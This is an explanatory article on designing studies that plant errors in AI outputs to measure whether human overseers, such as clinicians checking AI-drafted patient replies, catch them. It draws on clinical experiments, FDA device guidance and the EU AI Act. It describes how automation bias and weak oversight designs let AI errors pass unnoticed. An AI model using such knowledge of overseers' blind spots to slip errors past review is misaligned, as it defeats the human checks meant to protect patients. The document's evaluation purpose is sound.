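# Designing human-subject validation studies of whether overseers catch AI errors

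## What it means to test whether overseers catch AI errors

Many organisations use AI systems on the understanding that a person, the overseer, will check the outputs and correct any errors. A validation study tests this arrangement before anyone depends on it. People who resemble the future overseers do the real job with the real software, researchers insert known errors into the AI system's outputs, and observers count how many the overseers stop in time. The method comes mostly from medical device engineering, where manufacturers use it to test whether people can operate a new device safely.

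Biro and colleagues reported a small experiment along these lines in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor went through 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists: a typo in a medication's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

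Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Five doctors flagged the reply about the child. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each of those drafts without correcting the error.

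In hospital pilots of AI-drafted replies, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Researchers often track edit distance, a measure of how much the final reply differs from the draft. Edits alone don't show how well clinicians catch errors, because clinicians can make many edits and still miss most of the serious errors.

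An opinion survey alone would also have falsely reassured the researchers, because 90% of the doctors in the experiment said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

The experiment included only 20 doctors, and because all of them worked with AI drafts, it does not show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing unaided. More than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, probably a much higher share than a hospital would tolerate in daily work. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. If they are right, a more reliable system could make its overseers even less vigilant, and they could catch a smaller share of errors in practice than the doctors did in the experiment.

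Much of the other research on AI-drafted replies concerns the drafts themselves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there built a tool that compares AI drafts with real responses from health professionals, then analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. Such work can help estimate the error rate in use, meaning the share of AI outputs that are wrong in real work. Measuring how often the person reviewing those outputs notices the errors takes a separate study.

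### An invented example: nurses who check AI drafts

A hypothetical clinic uses an AI system to draft replies to patients. A nurse reads each draft, changes it if necessary and sends it. One draft in 200 contains a serious error, such as a wrong dose or advice to wait when the patient needs an ambulance. The clinic plans a study of 15 nurses before relying on them to catch such errors. Each nurse will see 8 planted errors, which the researchers have added to the drafts, so the study offers 120 chances to catch an error.

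A nurse catches an error when she notices it and acts in time to prevent the harm. If she doubts a dose but sends the reply anyway, she has not caught the error. The catch rate is the share of errors that the nurses catch. The false alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that they wrongly reject or change. The clinic needs both rates, because a nurse who rewrote every draft would catch many errors but save no time.

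Planting errors lets the researchers know in advance what the nurses should catch. The AI system makes its own errors, but only 1 in 200 drafts contains a serious one, so a nurse would have to read 1,600 drafts on average to meet eight, and the study as a whole would need 24,000. Any real error a nurse missed would also reach a patient. And an error that everybody missed would leave no trace in the clinic's records, so the clinic could never be sure how many there had been.

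Suppose the invented clinic handles 10,000 drafts a year, about 50 of which contain a serious error. If the nurses catch 90% of those, five reach patients. If the nurses do no better than the doctors whom Biro and colleagues tested, about 33 do. The clinic would look the same on paper in both cases, because a qualified human reviews every message.

### What effective oversight depends on

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight of AI. Computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers developed it from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science research centre in Germany. The framework defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and intervene when professional judgment,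 established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having someone watch the screen is not enough by itself.

The framework covers more than one kind of overseer. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. A developer who watches for a gradual decline in accuracy over many patients is doing systemic oversight, and a compliance officer may supervise both people. Validation studies with planted errors test real-time oversight, where one person can stop a bad output before it causes harm.

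According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer's effectiveness in detecting errors depends on three things: whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer is capable of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. In the invented clinic, a wrong dose is detectable only if the nurse can see the prescription next to the draft. Her capability depends on what she knows. If she has never learned the signs of ketoacidosis, she will not notice that the draft omits them. To intervene, she needs a way to hold or rewrite the reply and enough time to use it. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an extreme case in which intervention could not work. In 2018 a self-driving car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian.

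In each of these cases the patient gets a bad reply, but the remedies differ. The clinic might have to redesign the screen, train the nurses, or give them fewer messages per hour. If a study records only hits and misses, the clinic will learn that it has a problem but not which one. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

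Even a capable nurse with the prescription in front of her may approve the draft without checking it carefully. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists mostly treat it as a problem of attention, and that its suspected causes include tiredness, workload, training, screen design and whether the person has to answer for the outcome.

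Wrong AI suggestions can have a large effect on reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy, so these differences probably overstate how much wrong suggestions lowered it compared with reading alone. Still, when very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion, it is hard to assume that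 experience solves the problem.

People can also trust algorithms too little. Laux and Ruschemeier point to algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate, and they worry that measures against automation bias will make overseers overcorrect. In the invented clinic, overcorrecting would raise the false alarm rate.

### A test borrowed from medical devices

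Human factors engineering is the discipline of designing equipment around what people can and cannot reliably do. In medicine it has a settled procedure. The international standard is IEC 62366-1, on usability engineering for medical devices. The main American text is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued to replace its guidance from 2000. The FDA's recommendations are not legally binding, and manufacturers may propose other approaches.

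The FDA revised its human factors guidance for medical devices on 3 August 2026. It updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and removed an appendix containing a sample report, according to Research Collective, a medical device human factors firm. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that the expectations for validation testing did not fundamentally change.

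Ordinary risk analysis multiplies the severity of a harm by its probability, but the FDA considers the probability of use errors very difficult to determine. A use error is an action or failure to act that leads to a result other than the one intended or expected. The FDA adds that many such errors are found only by watching people use the device. Manufacturers therefore concentrate on errors that could do serious harm, and they observe users, usually in simulated use, where participants do the real task with the real interface under staged conditions so that mistakes harm nobody. A participant might treat a manikin in place of a patient. The invented clinic would load a copy of its inbox with fictional patients and make sure that no replies were delivered.

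The FDA sets four conditions for a validation test, and each carries over to the nurses.

- The participants represent the intended users. The clinic has to recruit nurses who would do the checking in practice. Doctors, or employees of the company that sells the software, will not do.
- The participants perform all the critical tasks, which are those that would or could cause serious harm if someone did them wrongly or left them undone. Stopping a draft with a dangerous dose is one.
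- The interface represents the final design. Manufacturers run formative studies earlier, during design, to find problems and fix them, but results from a half-finished product do not apply directly to the finished one.
- The test conditions are realistic enough to represent actual use. If nurses normally check drafts between phone calls, a silent room with nothing else to do will flatter them.

The third condition is more demanding for AI than it seems, because the FDA counts all the information a device transmits to its user as part of the interface. On that reading, the drafts are part of the interface, so updating the underlying model changes the interface even if the layout stays the same. The new model may make fewer errors, or errors that are harder to spot, and in either case the clinic would be relying on a test of an interface it no longer uses.

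Device testing is an imperfect model for oversight testing in two more ways. First, a typical device test uses a working device to find out whether people can operate it, whereas in an oversight test researchers make the AI system fail on purpose to find out whether people notice. Second, the FDA's 2016 definition of a use error excludes results caused by device failure alone, but a dangerous reply that a nurse approves has two causes, the bad draft and the approval. The FDA's scheme allows for hazards that involve both use and device failure, so it can include missed AI errors.

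The other difference is what it takes to pass. The FDA sets no passing percentage. It wants the results to show no use errors that could cause serious harm and that a change to the interface could remove or reduce. When participants make a dangerous mistake, the manufacturer looks for the cause and asks whether a better design would have prevented it. That practice is worth keeping, but a hospital that wants to know how many bad replies will reach its patients also needs a catch rate. With it, the hospital needs an acceptance criterion, which is the result, fixed before the study, that the oversight arrangement must reach to pass. The 15 nurses in the invented study match the FDA's general minimum for each group of users, which is meant for finding design problems.

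### The requirement in European law

Hospitals and software companies have their own reasons to want such a test, and in Europe the law adds another. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

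The obligation does not apply yet. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amending regulation that extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include education, hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems embedded in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so a tool like the one in the invented clinic may or may not be among them.

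Article 14 does not require anyone to measure a catch rate. When the Act was a proposal, the piece in The Parliament Magazine urged lawmakers to require randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of approving high-risk systems, and to keep a system out of use if overseers could not prevent its biases. The final Article 14 includes neither provision.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the details will come from technical standards and that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them. The standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, released its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The contents list includes a clause on automation bias and human factors with two parts, "Awareness of automation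 bias" and "Testing for automation bias". Both parts and the next clause start on page 21, so the part on testing can be a few paragraphs long at most. The heading doesn't show whether "testing" will mean an experiment with overseers or something much lighter.

### Checklists and experiments

To test whether oversight at the invented clinic is effective, an inspector could choose from a continuum of methods, from checklists to experiments, that Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*.

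With a checklist, an auditor confirms that someone has told the overseers they tend to overtrust AI, that they have had adequate training, and that a stop button exists. Such an audit is cheap and resembles those that companies already know. The invented clinic could satisfy every item with a slide on automation bias, a half-day course and a button marked "discard draft", and its nurses might still send out most of the wrong doses. Langer and colleagues worry that checklists will lead people to assume compliance without ensuring that the oversight works. The list also has no natural end, because one can always add another item about the overseer's skills or the length of her shift.

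In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers observe whether they detect the bad outputs and override them correctly. This provides direct evidence, but it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not transfer. A hospital can infer very little about radiologists who check scans from a good catch rate among nurses who check messages. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat such a test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff, and that reliable conclusions often require several studies.

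They propose combining the two. An organisation might start with a checklist and move on to an experiment if the result is not clear enough. This is sensible up to a point, but an unclear result seems to be the wrong trigger, because the dangerous case is a clinic that clearly passes the checklist while errors go through. The doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues were qualified, practising and free to rewrite any draft, so an auditor with a checklist would have found little to criticise.

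Medical device practice suggests a different trigger for requiring an experiment. The FDA wants human factors data in marketing submissions for devices that could cause serious harm if a user does a task wrongly or fails to do it. If regulators followed the same rule for AI, they would require an experiment only where a missed error could cause serious harm, and checklists would suffice elsewhere. It is also easy to overestimate the expense of an experiment. Biro and colleagues needed only 20 doctors and 18 messages to find that most of the errors went uncaught. A study of that size can show that a catch rate is very low, though showing that it is high takes a larger one.

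Langer and colleagues argue that without concrete standards, virtually any form of oversight could count as compliant, especially when the organisation explains its choices after the fact. If the clinic writes down an acceptance criterion before the first nurse takes part in the experiment, it becomes much harder to justify the oversight this way.

The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is especially hard to enforce because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, awareness is an internal state. They argue that a provider could not meet the duty with a simple notice, since the Act demands effective oversight and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not provide it. But automation bias would be difficult to prove in court. A single bad decision rarely shows it, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI, and re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment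 would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps on decisions for signs that the overseer was hardly reading.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies are very willing to accept the cost. A study before deployment would avoid several obstacles they describe. It would collect many decisions from many overseers and record what they do, so researchers wouldn't have to guess what the overseers were aware of. To attribute the misses specifically to automation bias, the researchers would also need a comparison group that works without the AI system. The clinic doesn't need that comparison if it only wants to know whether its patients are safe.

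The remaining obstacle is that experts may disagree about whether an output is wrong. Researchers can plant a wrong dose because pharmacists agree on the right one. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a less settled example, in which an AI system selects candidates for job interviews and its provider has declared that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output is unfair by the provider's rule. But an overseer might reasonably accept a difference of one person, and the provider's rule does not necessarily match EU discrimination law. In such cases, someone must decide what the overseer should have done before a study can score her.

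## What counts as a catch and how to score it

Suppose a draft in the invented clinic tells a patient to take a weekly tablet every day. The prescription, which is one click away, gives the correct instruction. To catch the error, the nurse must complete six steps, and she can fail at any of them.

| Step | How the nurse fails | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Look | She approves the draft after its first line and never opens the prescription. | The software's log shows four seconds on the draft and no click. |
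| Notice | She reads "every day" and "once a week", and the mismatch doesn't strike her. | The log shows that she opened the prescription, but she recalls nothing odd. |
| Judge | She sees the mismatch and assumes the doctor has changed the dose. | When an observer asks, she mentions the mismatch and explains it away. |
| Act | She thinks the draft is wrong but sends it, because stopping it would mean phoning the doctor. | She admits to doubts about a reply that went out unchanged. |
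| Act correctly | She changes "every day" to "every other day". | The final text still contains a dangerous dose. |
| Act in time | She sends the draft, has second thoughts and writes again two days later. | The correction's time stamp is too late. |

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring, which involves judging, and intervention, which involves acting. They count knowing which interventions are available as part of monitoring. If a nurse sends a doubtful draft because she doesn't know she can hold it, that is a monitoring failure, even though it looks like a failure to act.

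People can leave errors uncorrected even when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list that marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always three points off, because the exercise deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. The teachers then entered the grade they thought was right. When the proposed grade was too low, their own grades were off by an average of about 1.4 points if the proposal was attributed to a colleague and about 1.6 points if it was attributed to an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too high, the label made no significant difference.

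The list made the right grade easy to work out, so Goulas and colleagues interpret the extra 0.3 points as reluctance to overrule the AI. That is plausible, but an AI label could also have led some teachers to skim the list.

A teacher who raised the 5 to a 6 moved the grade in the right direction but left most of the error in place. Researchers can measure how far a grade still is from the correct one, but they need a yes-or-no rule for the nurses' replies. For each planted error, they should write down in advance what the final reply must contain or leave out. If a nurse forwards the draft to a doctor who fixes it before the patient sees it, she has caught the error. If she rewrites a paragraph because she dislikes its tone and happens to remove the wrong dose, the patient is safe, but she hasn't noticed the error. Researchers should count such accidental fixes separately from catches,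 because the clinic can't rely on them happening again.

Clinicians edit nearly all AI drafts, so if every edit to a correct draft counted as a false alarm, the false alarm rate would approach 100%. It makes more sense to count only rejections of correct drafts and unnecessary changes to their medical content.

### An experiment that separated noticing from acting

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured what people thought of an AI output separately from what they did about it. The EduPanel system uses AI to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten such qualities on their own. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

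The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the tampering. Afterwards they discarded 8 of the 34 altered scores, for reasons such as unclear consensus among the experts. They compared the remaining 26 planted errors with 80 AI scores that were correct to within a point.

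Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert rated her agreement at 2 or lower. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores. Larger errors were easier to detect. The experts caught 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. The overall 44% therefore depends on the mix of error sizes the researchers planted.

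In the terms used for the nurses, 44% is a detection rate, not a catch rate, because expressing disagreement doesn't stop the error. The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised wrong outputs without changing their ratings. But the experts had settled on a score before they saw the AI's, so an expert who disagreed with a wrong AI score may have been right to keep her own. Of the revisions they made after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards the wrong score.

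A nurse who starts from a draft has no earlier answer of her own to keep, so if she changes nothing, the patient gets the draft. A study that only asked nurses to rate each draft would therefore overstate their catch rate, because it would count errors they suspected but didn't correct.

The 10% false alarm rate is also uncertain, because a single researcher settled the correct scores, partly with the help of the AI's commentary, and the experts' own blind ratings agreed only moderately. Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable differences of opinion. In the invented clinic, planting errors that contradict a prescription can largely avoid this problem.

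### Telling errors apart from correct outputs

Overseers can raise their catch rate simply by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can distinguish two things, such as correct and incorrect outputs, and how readily they report one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how people detect AI errors, including inaccurate and unfair outputs.

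The theory starts from the idea that evidence is noisy. Each draft gives the nurse some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong drafts look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct drafts look odd. The impressions from correct drafts and from wrong drafts therefore form two overlapping bell curves when plotted. The nurse objects to any draft that seems more suspicious than her threshold. An objection to a wrong draft is a hit, and an objection to a correct one is a false alarm. If she lowers the threshold, she gets more hits and more false alarms.

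Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If someone objects to wrong and correct drafts at the same rate, her d′ is 0, no matter how many errors she stops.

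For the experts in EduPanel, z(44%) is −0.15 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.13. A hypothetical second group that flags 70% of the errors and 35% of the correct outputs would have a d′ of 0.52 + 0.39, or about 0.91. This group would catch far more errors than the experts but would be worse at telling them from correct outputs. The theory predicts that the EduPanel experts would have detected about 77% of the errors if they had lowered their threshold until they too rejected 35% of the correct scores.

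Response bias describes where people set their threshold for objecting. A common measure is c, the negative of the average of the same two z values. It is 0 for a neutral threshold and positive for people who need strong evidence before they object. The EduPanel experts score about 0.72 and the imagined group −0.07, so the experts were much more reluctant to object.

The clinic can use these measures to see what a software change has achieved. Suppose it adds a red banner that reads "AI can make mistakes", and the nurses go from flagging 44% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones to flagging 70% and 35%. The banner has made them more suspicious but no better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. Displaying the prescription beside the draft might raise d′, because the nurses would have better evidence.

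Dong and colleagues also report a measure that does not depend on a single threshold. In random pairs of one planted error and one correct score, the experts gave the planted error the lower agreement rating 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A d′ of 1.13 implies about 79% if the two bell curves are equally wide, so the simple version of the theory fits these experts fairly well. To calculate the same measure, the clinic would have to ask the nurses to rate their confidence in each draft. Nurses don't do this in real work, and it might make them more careful.

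If a nurse catches all 8 planted errors, her d′ has no finite value, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to count 8 catches as 7.5 and 0 catches as 0.5. Even then, each nurse's d′ will be very rough, because it is based on so few errors.

The researchers also have to choose what to count as a hit. If they calculate d′ from the replies the nurses finally send, they mix the ability to see errors with the willingness to act on them. It would be safer for the clinic to record both whether a nurse doubted a draft and whether she stopped it.

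### What the rates mean when errors are rare

In the invented clinic, 1,000 drafts contain about 5 serious errors and 995 correct replies. Nurses with a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10% would catch about 2 errors and raise about 100 false alarms. At 70% and 35%, they would catch 3 or 4 errors and raise about 350 false alarms. A study with 8 planted errors in a short session would give a much more flattering ratio, even if both rates were exactly the same as in daily work. (They may not be, since people can behave differently when errors are rare.)

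The arrangement with the lower d′ could still be the better one. Over a year of 10,000 drafts, nurses with a 70% catch rate and a 35% false-alarm rate would stop 13 more serious errors than nurses with rates of 44% and 10%. They would also raise roughly 2,500 more false alarms, or about 190 for each additional error stopped. If a needless correction takes two minutes, stopping one more serious error would take a little over six hours of a nurse's time. Many clinics would probably accept that if the error could kill someone, and refuse if it would only waste an appointment.

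### What to compare the overseers with

If nobody checked the drafts, 995 of every 1,000 would be correct. A nurse who catches 44% of the errors and needlessly changes 10% of the correct drafts makes the right decision on only about 898, so she scores worse on plain accuracy than no review. This comparison is unfair to her, because a needless change to a correct draft usually leaves a safe reply, but it shows why a study needs baselines and a clear idea of which mistakes matter.

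*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that oversight could count as successful if people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than people working without it. In the experiment, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the experiment was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants gave their own verdicts before they saw the advice, and those verdicts provided a human-alone baseline.

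Participants' accuracy with the advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, while the accuracy of their verdicts before the advice did not fall significantly. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three they did better than the AI but worse than people without it, so they met one criterion and failed the other. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had deteriorated.

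The catch rate can be calculated from the accuracy figures only for the last block. All of the advice there was wrong, so participants must have overruled 58% of it. The sound and picture in that block also came from different recordings, which gave participants an extra clue. In the first block, nine pieces of advice were right and one was wrong. Accuracy there would be 81% if every participant caught the error and they overruled 21% of the correct advice, but also if nobody caught the error and they overruled about 10% of the correct advice.

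Another baseline is the score people would get by accepting every answer the AI gives. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared participants' performance with this baseline in two experiments. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language, and most participants knew little about the subject. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI chose the right one 75% of the time.

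*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes the first experiment in detail. 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying the AI's direct answers. The half who also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation reached 73%, against 69% for the others. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis they improved accuracy on the questions the AI had got wrong.

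In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although the AI's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree, not catch an error. When people can converse with an AI system, its accuracy when asked directly is therefore not quite the same baseline as the accuracy they would get by accepting whatever it tells them. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing everyone the same fixed output, as the invented clinic would with its drafts.

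Recchia and colleagues did this in the second experiment, paying 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw a prewritten answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were mostly but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. That group got 73% right and the other got 74%, not a significant difference. Accepting every GPT-4 answer without research would have scored 75%, so the freelancers must have overruled about as many right answers as wrong ones.

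Research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, so they took it to be correct. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A separate group of ten people who researched without AI help also averaged 73%, with individual scores from 50% to 90%, but the group was small and not randomly assigned, so it can't support a firm comparison.

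Recchia and colleagues tested simple aids on two-option questions with laypeople, and they write that little can be concluded from these null results about stronger methods, such as a debate between AI systems in front of a human judge. Experts who reviewed the research questions for the AI's wrong answers thought only 39% of those questions were likely to help. The second experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Nurses checking doses know far more about their task than the freelancers knew about Lojban, and their results could be much better.

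### Why a good team result is not a catch rate

People and AI together can outperform both people alone and AI alone even if nobody examines the AI's answers critically. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who conversed with a language model did better on difficult questions than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations, all about factual questions, and found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than people who answered incorrectly, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

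The evidence for this is indirect. Hard questions may simply have led to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear in a second task, which was about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. But an invented example shows that the strategy would work. An AI system gets 70 out of 100 two-option questions right. A person knows the answers to 30, and the AI is right on 21 of those. If she answers her 30 and copies the AI on the other 70, where it is right 49 times, the team scores 79. That beats both the AI's 70 and the roughly 65 she would score alone by guessing the rest. She has corrected 9 of the AI's 30 errors, but all on questions she could answer without help, so she would add nothing to the score of a later model that got those questions right.

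Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show how a gain in accuracy can come mostly from good advice. On questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence, laypeople answered 28.4% correctly alone. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, they reached 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Someone who saw only the overall gain could easily have thought people were correcting the model.

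The same caution applies to a much larger study, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women that Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. This is good evidence that the AI-supported arrangement finds more cancers, but it does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

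Suppose one AI system flags 80.5% of cancers, and the radiologists follow every flag but find nothing the AI missed. Another flags 70%, and the radiologists find 35% of the remaining 30%, which adds 10.5 points. Both teams detect 80.5% of cancers, but the radiologists catch none of the AI's misses in the first team and 35% in the second. If a software fault made both AI systems miss more cancers, only the second group of radiologists would offer any protection. To measure the catch rate, researchers would have to report separately on the cancers the AI failed to flag and the healthy women it wrongly flagged.

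A catch rate can't replace the team outcome either. Suppose that before the invented clinic bought its AI system, the nurses wrote every reply themselves and made a serious error in 1 of 500, or 20 a year across 10,000 messages. The AI drafts contain 50 serious errors a year. With a catch rate of 44%, the nurses stop 22 of them and 28 reach patients, 8 more than when the nurses wrote the replies themselves.

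For nurses checking AI drafts to send no more serious errors than nurses writing unaided, their catch rate must be at least 1 − h/e, where h is the unaided nurses' rate of serious errors and e is the AI system's. Here that is 1 − 20/50, or 60%, and slightly more if the nurses sometimes introduce errors when they change correct drafts. If unaided nurses made a serious error in 1 of 100 replies, the AI drafts would be an improvement even if nobody checked them. Fifteen nurses in a simulated inbox won't write enough replies to measure an error rate of 1 in 500, so the clinic would have to estimate the nurses' rate by reviewing a large sample of old messages.

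## Critical tasks and the AI errors that test them

Each nurse in the invented study will see only eight planted errors, so the clinic has to choose which of the AI system's possible mistakes to include. Device manufacturers face a similar choice among the tasks users perform with a device, and they put the critical tasks first. In 2016, the FDA defined a critical task as a user task that, if performed incorrectly or not at all, "would or could cause serious harm" to the patient or the user. Harm includes "compromised medical care", so a reply that delays a patient's treatment can count as harmful even if she recovers.

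The word "could" means a manufacturer can't leave out a task just because mistakes are unlikely. The FDA relies on severity because it considers the probability of use errors very hard to determine. The clinic has a further reason to rely on severity in an oversight study. It wants to find out how often nurses miss a wrong dose, so it can't use a guess at that number to decide whether to test wrong doses.

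Under the FDA's definition, checking that a reply belongs to the right patient is a critical task, however rarely the AI system confuses two patients. Suppose the clinic's system does so in 1 of 50,000 drafts, or about once in five years at 10,000 drafts a year. An analyst who multiplied probability by severity might rank the mix-up below a common but minor fault and drop it from the study.

If "could" is taken literally, almost every task is critical. A wrong opening time could leave a sick patient waiting outside a locked door. The clinic can ask its analysts to write down how each error would lead to serious harm, and exclude errors that would do so only after several further accidents. This reintroduces some judgement about probability, but only to remove far-fetched cases. The clinic will also need the error rate in actual use later, to estimate how many bad replies will reach patients.

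### The use-related risk analysis

Manufacturers record these decisions in a use-related risk analysis, a table that lists the user tasks and marks the critical ones. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), by two members of the FDA's human factors team, shows the layout that the agency recommends.

Each row begins with a task, such as reading the number on a blood glucose meter, and a possible use error. The next columns give the hazardous situation, which is the circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard, and the potential harm, which is the specific injury, such as sepsis or asphyxiation. The manufacturer rates the severity of the harm on its own scale and then marks whether the task is critical. The last two columns list the risk controls, which are measures to prevent the error or limit the harm, and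 the method for validating that they work. The table has no column for probability, as ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, noted in comments on the 2022 draft.

The table below shows three cases for the invented clinic, with the FDA's columns as rows. The top row adds the AI error, because the nurse has nothing to catch unless the AI system makes a mistake. Severity is rated from 1 to 5.

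| | Wrong dose | Missed emergency sign | Reply meant for another patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error | The draft tells a patient to take methotrexate, a weekly arthritis drug, every day. | A patient writes that one side of her face drooped for ten minutes. The draft offers an appointment next week. | The draft quotes another patient's normal potassium result and advises no change in tablets. |
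| Task | Compare the dose with the prescription. | Recognise a possible stroke warning and see that the draft ignores it. | Check whose result the draft quotes. |
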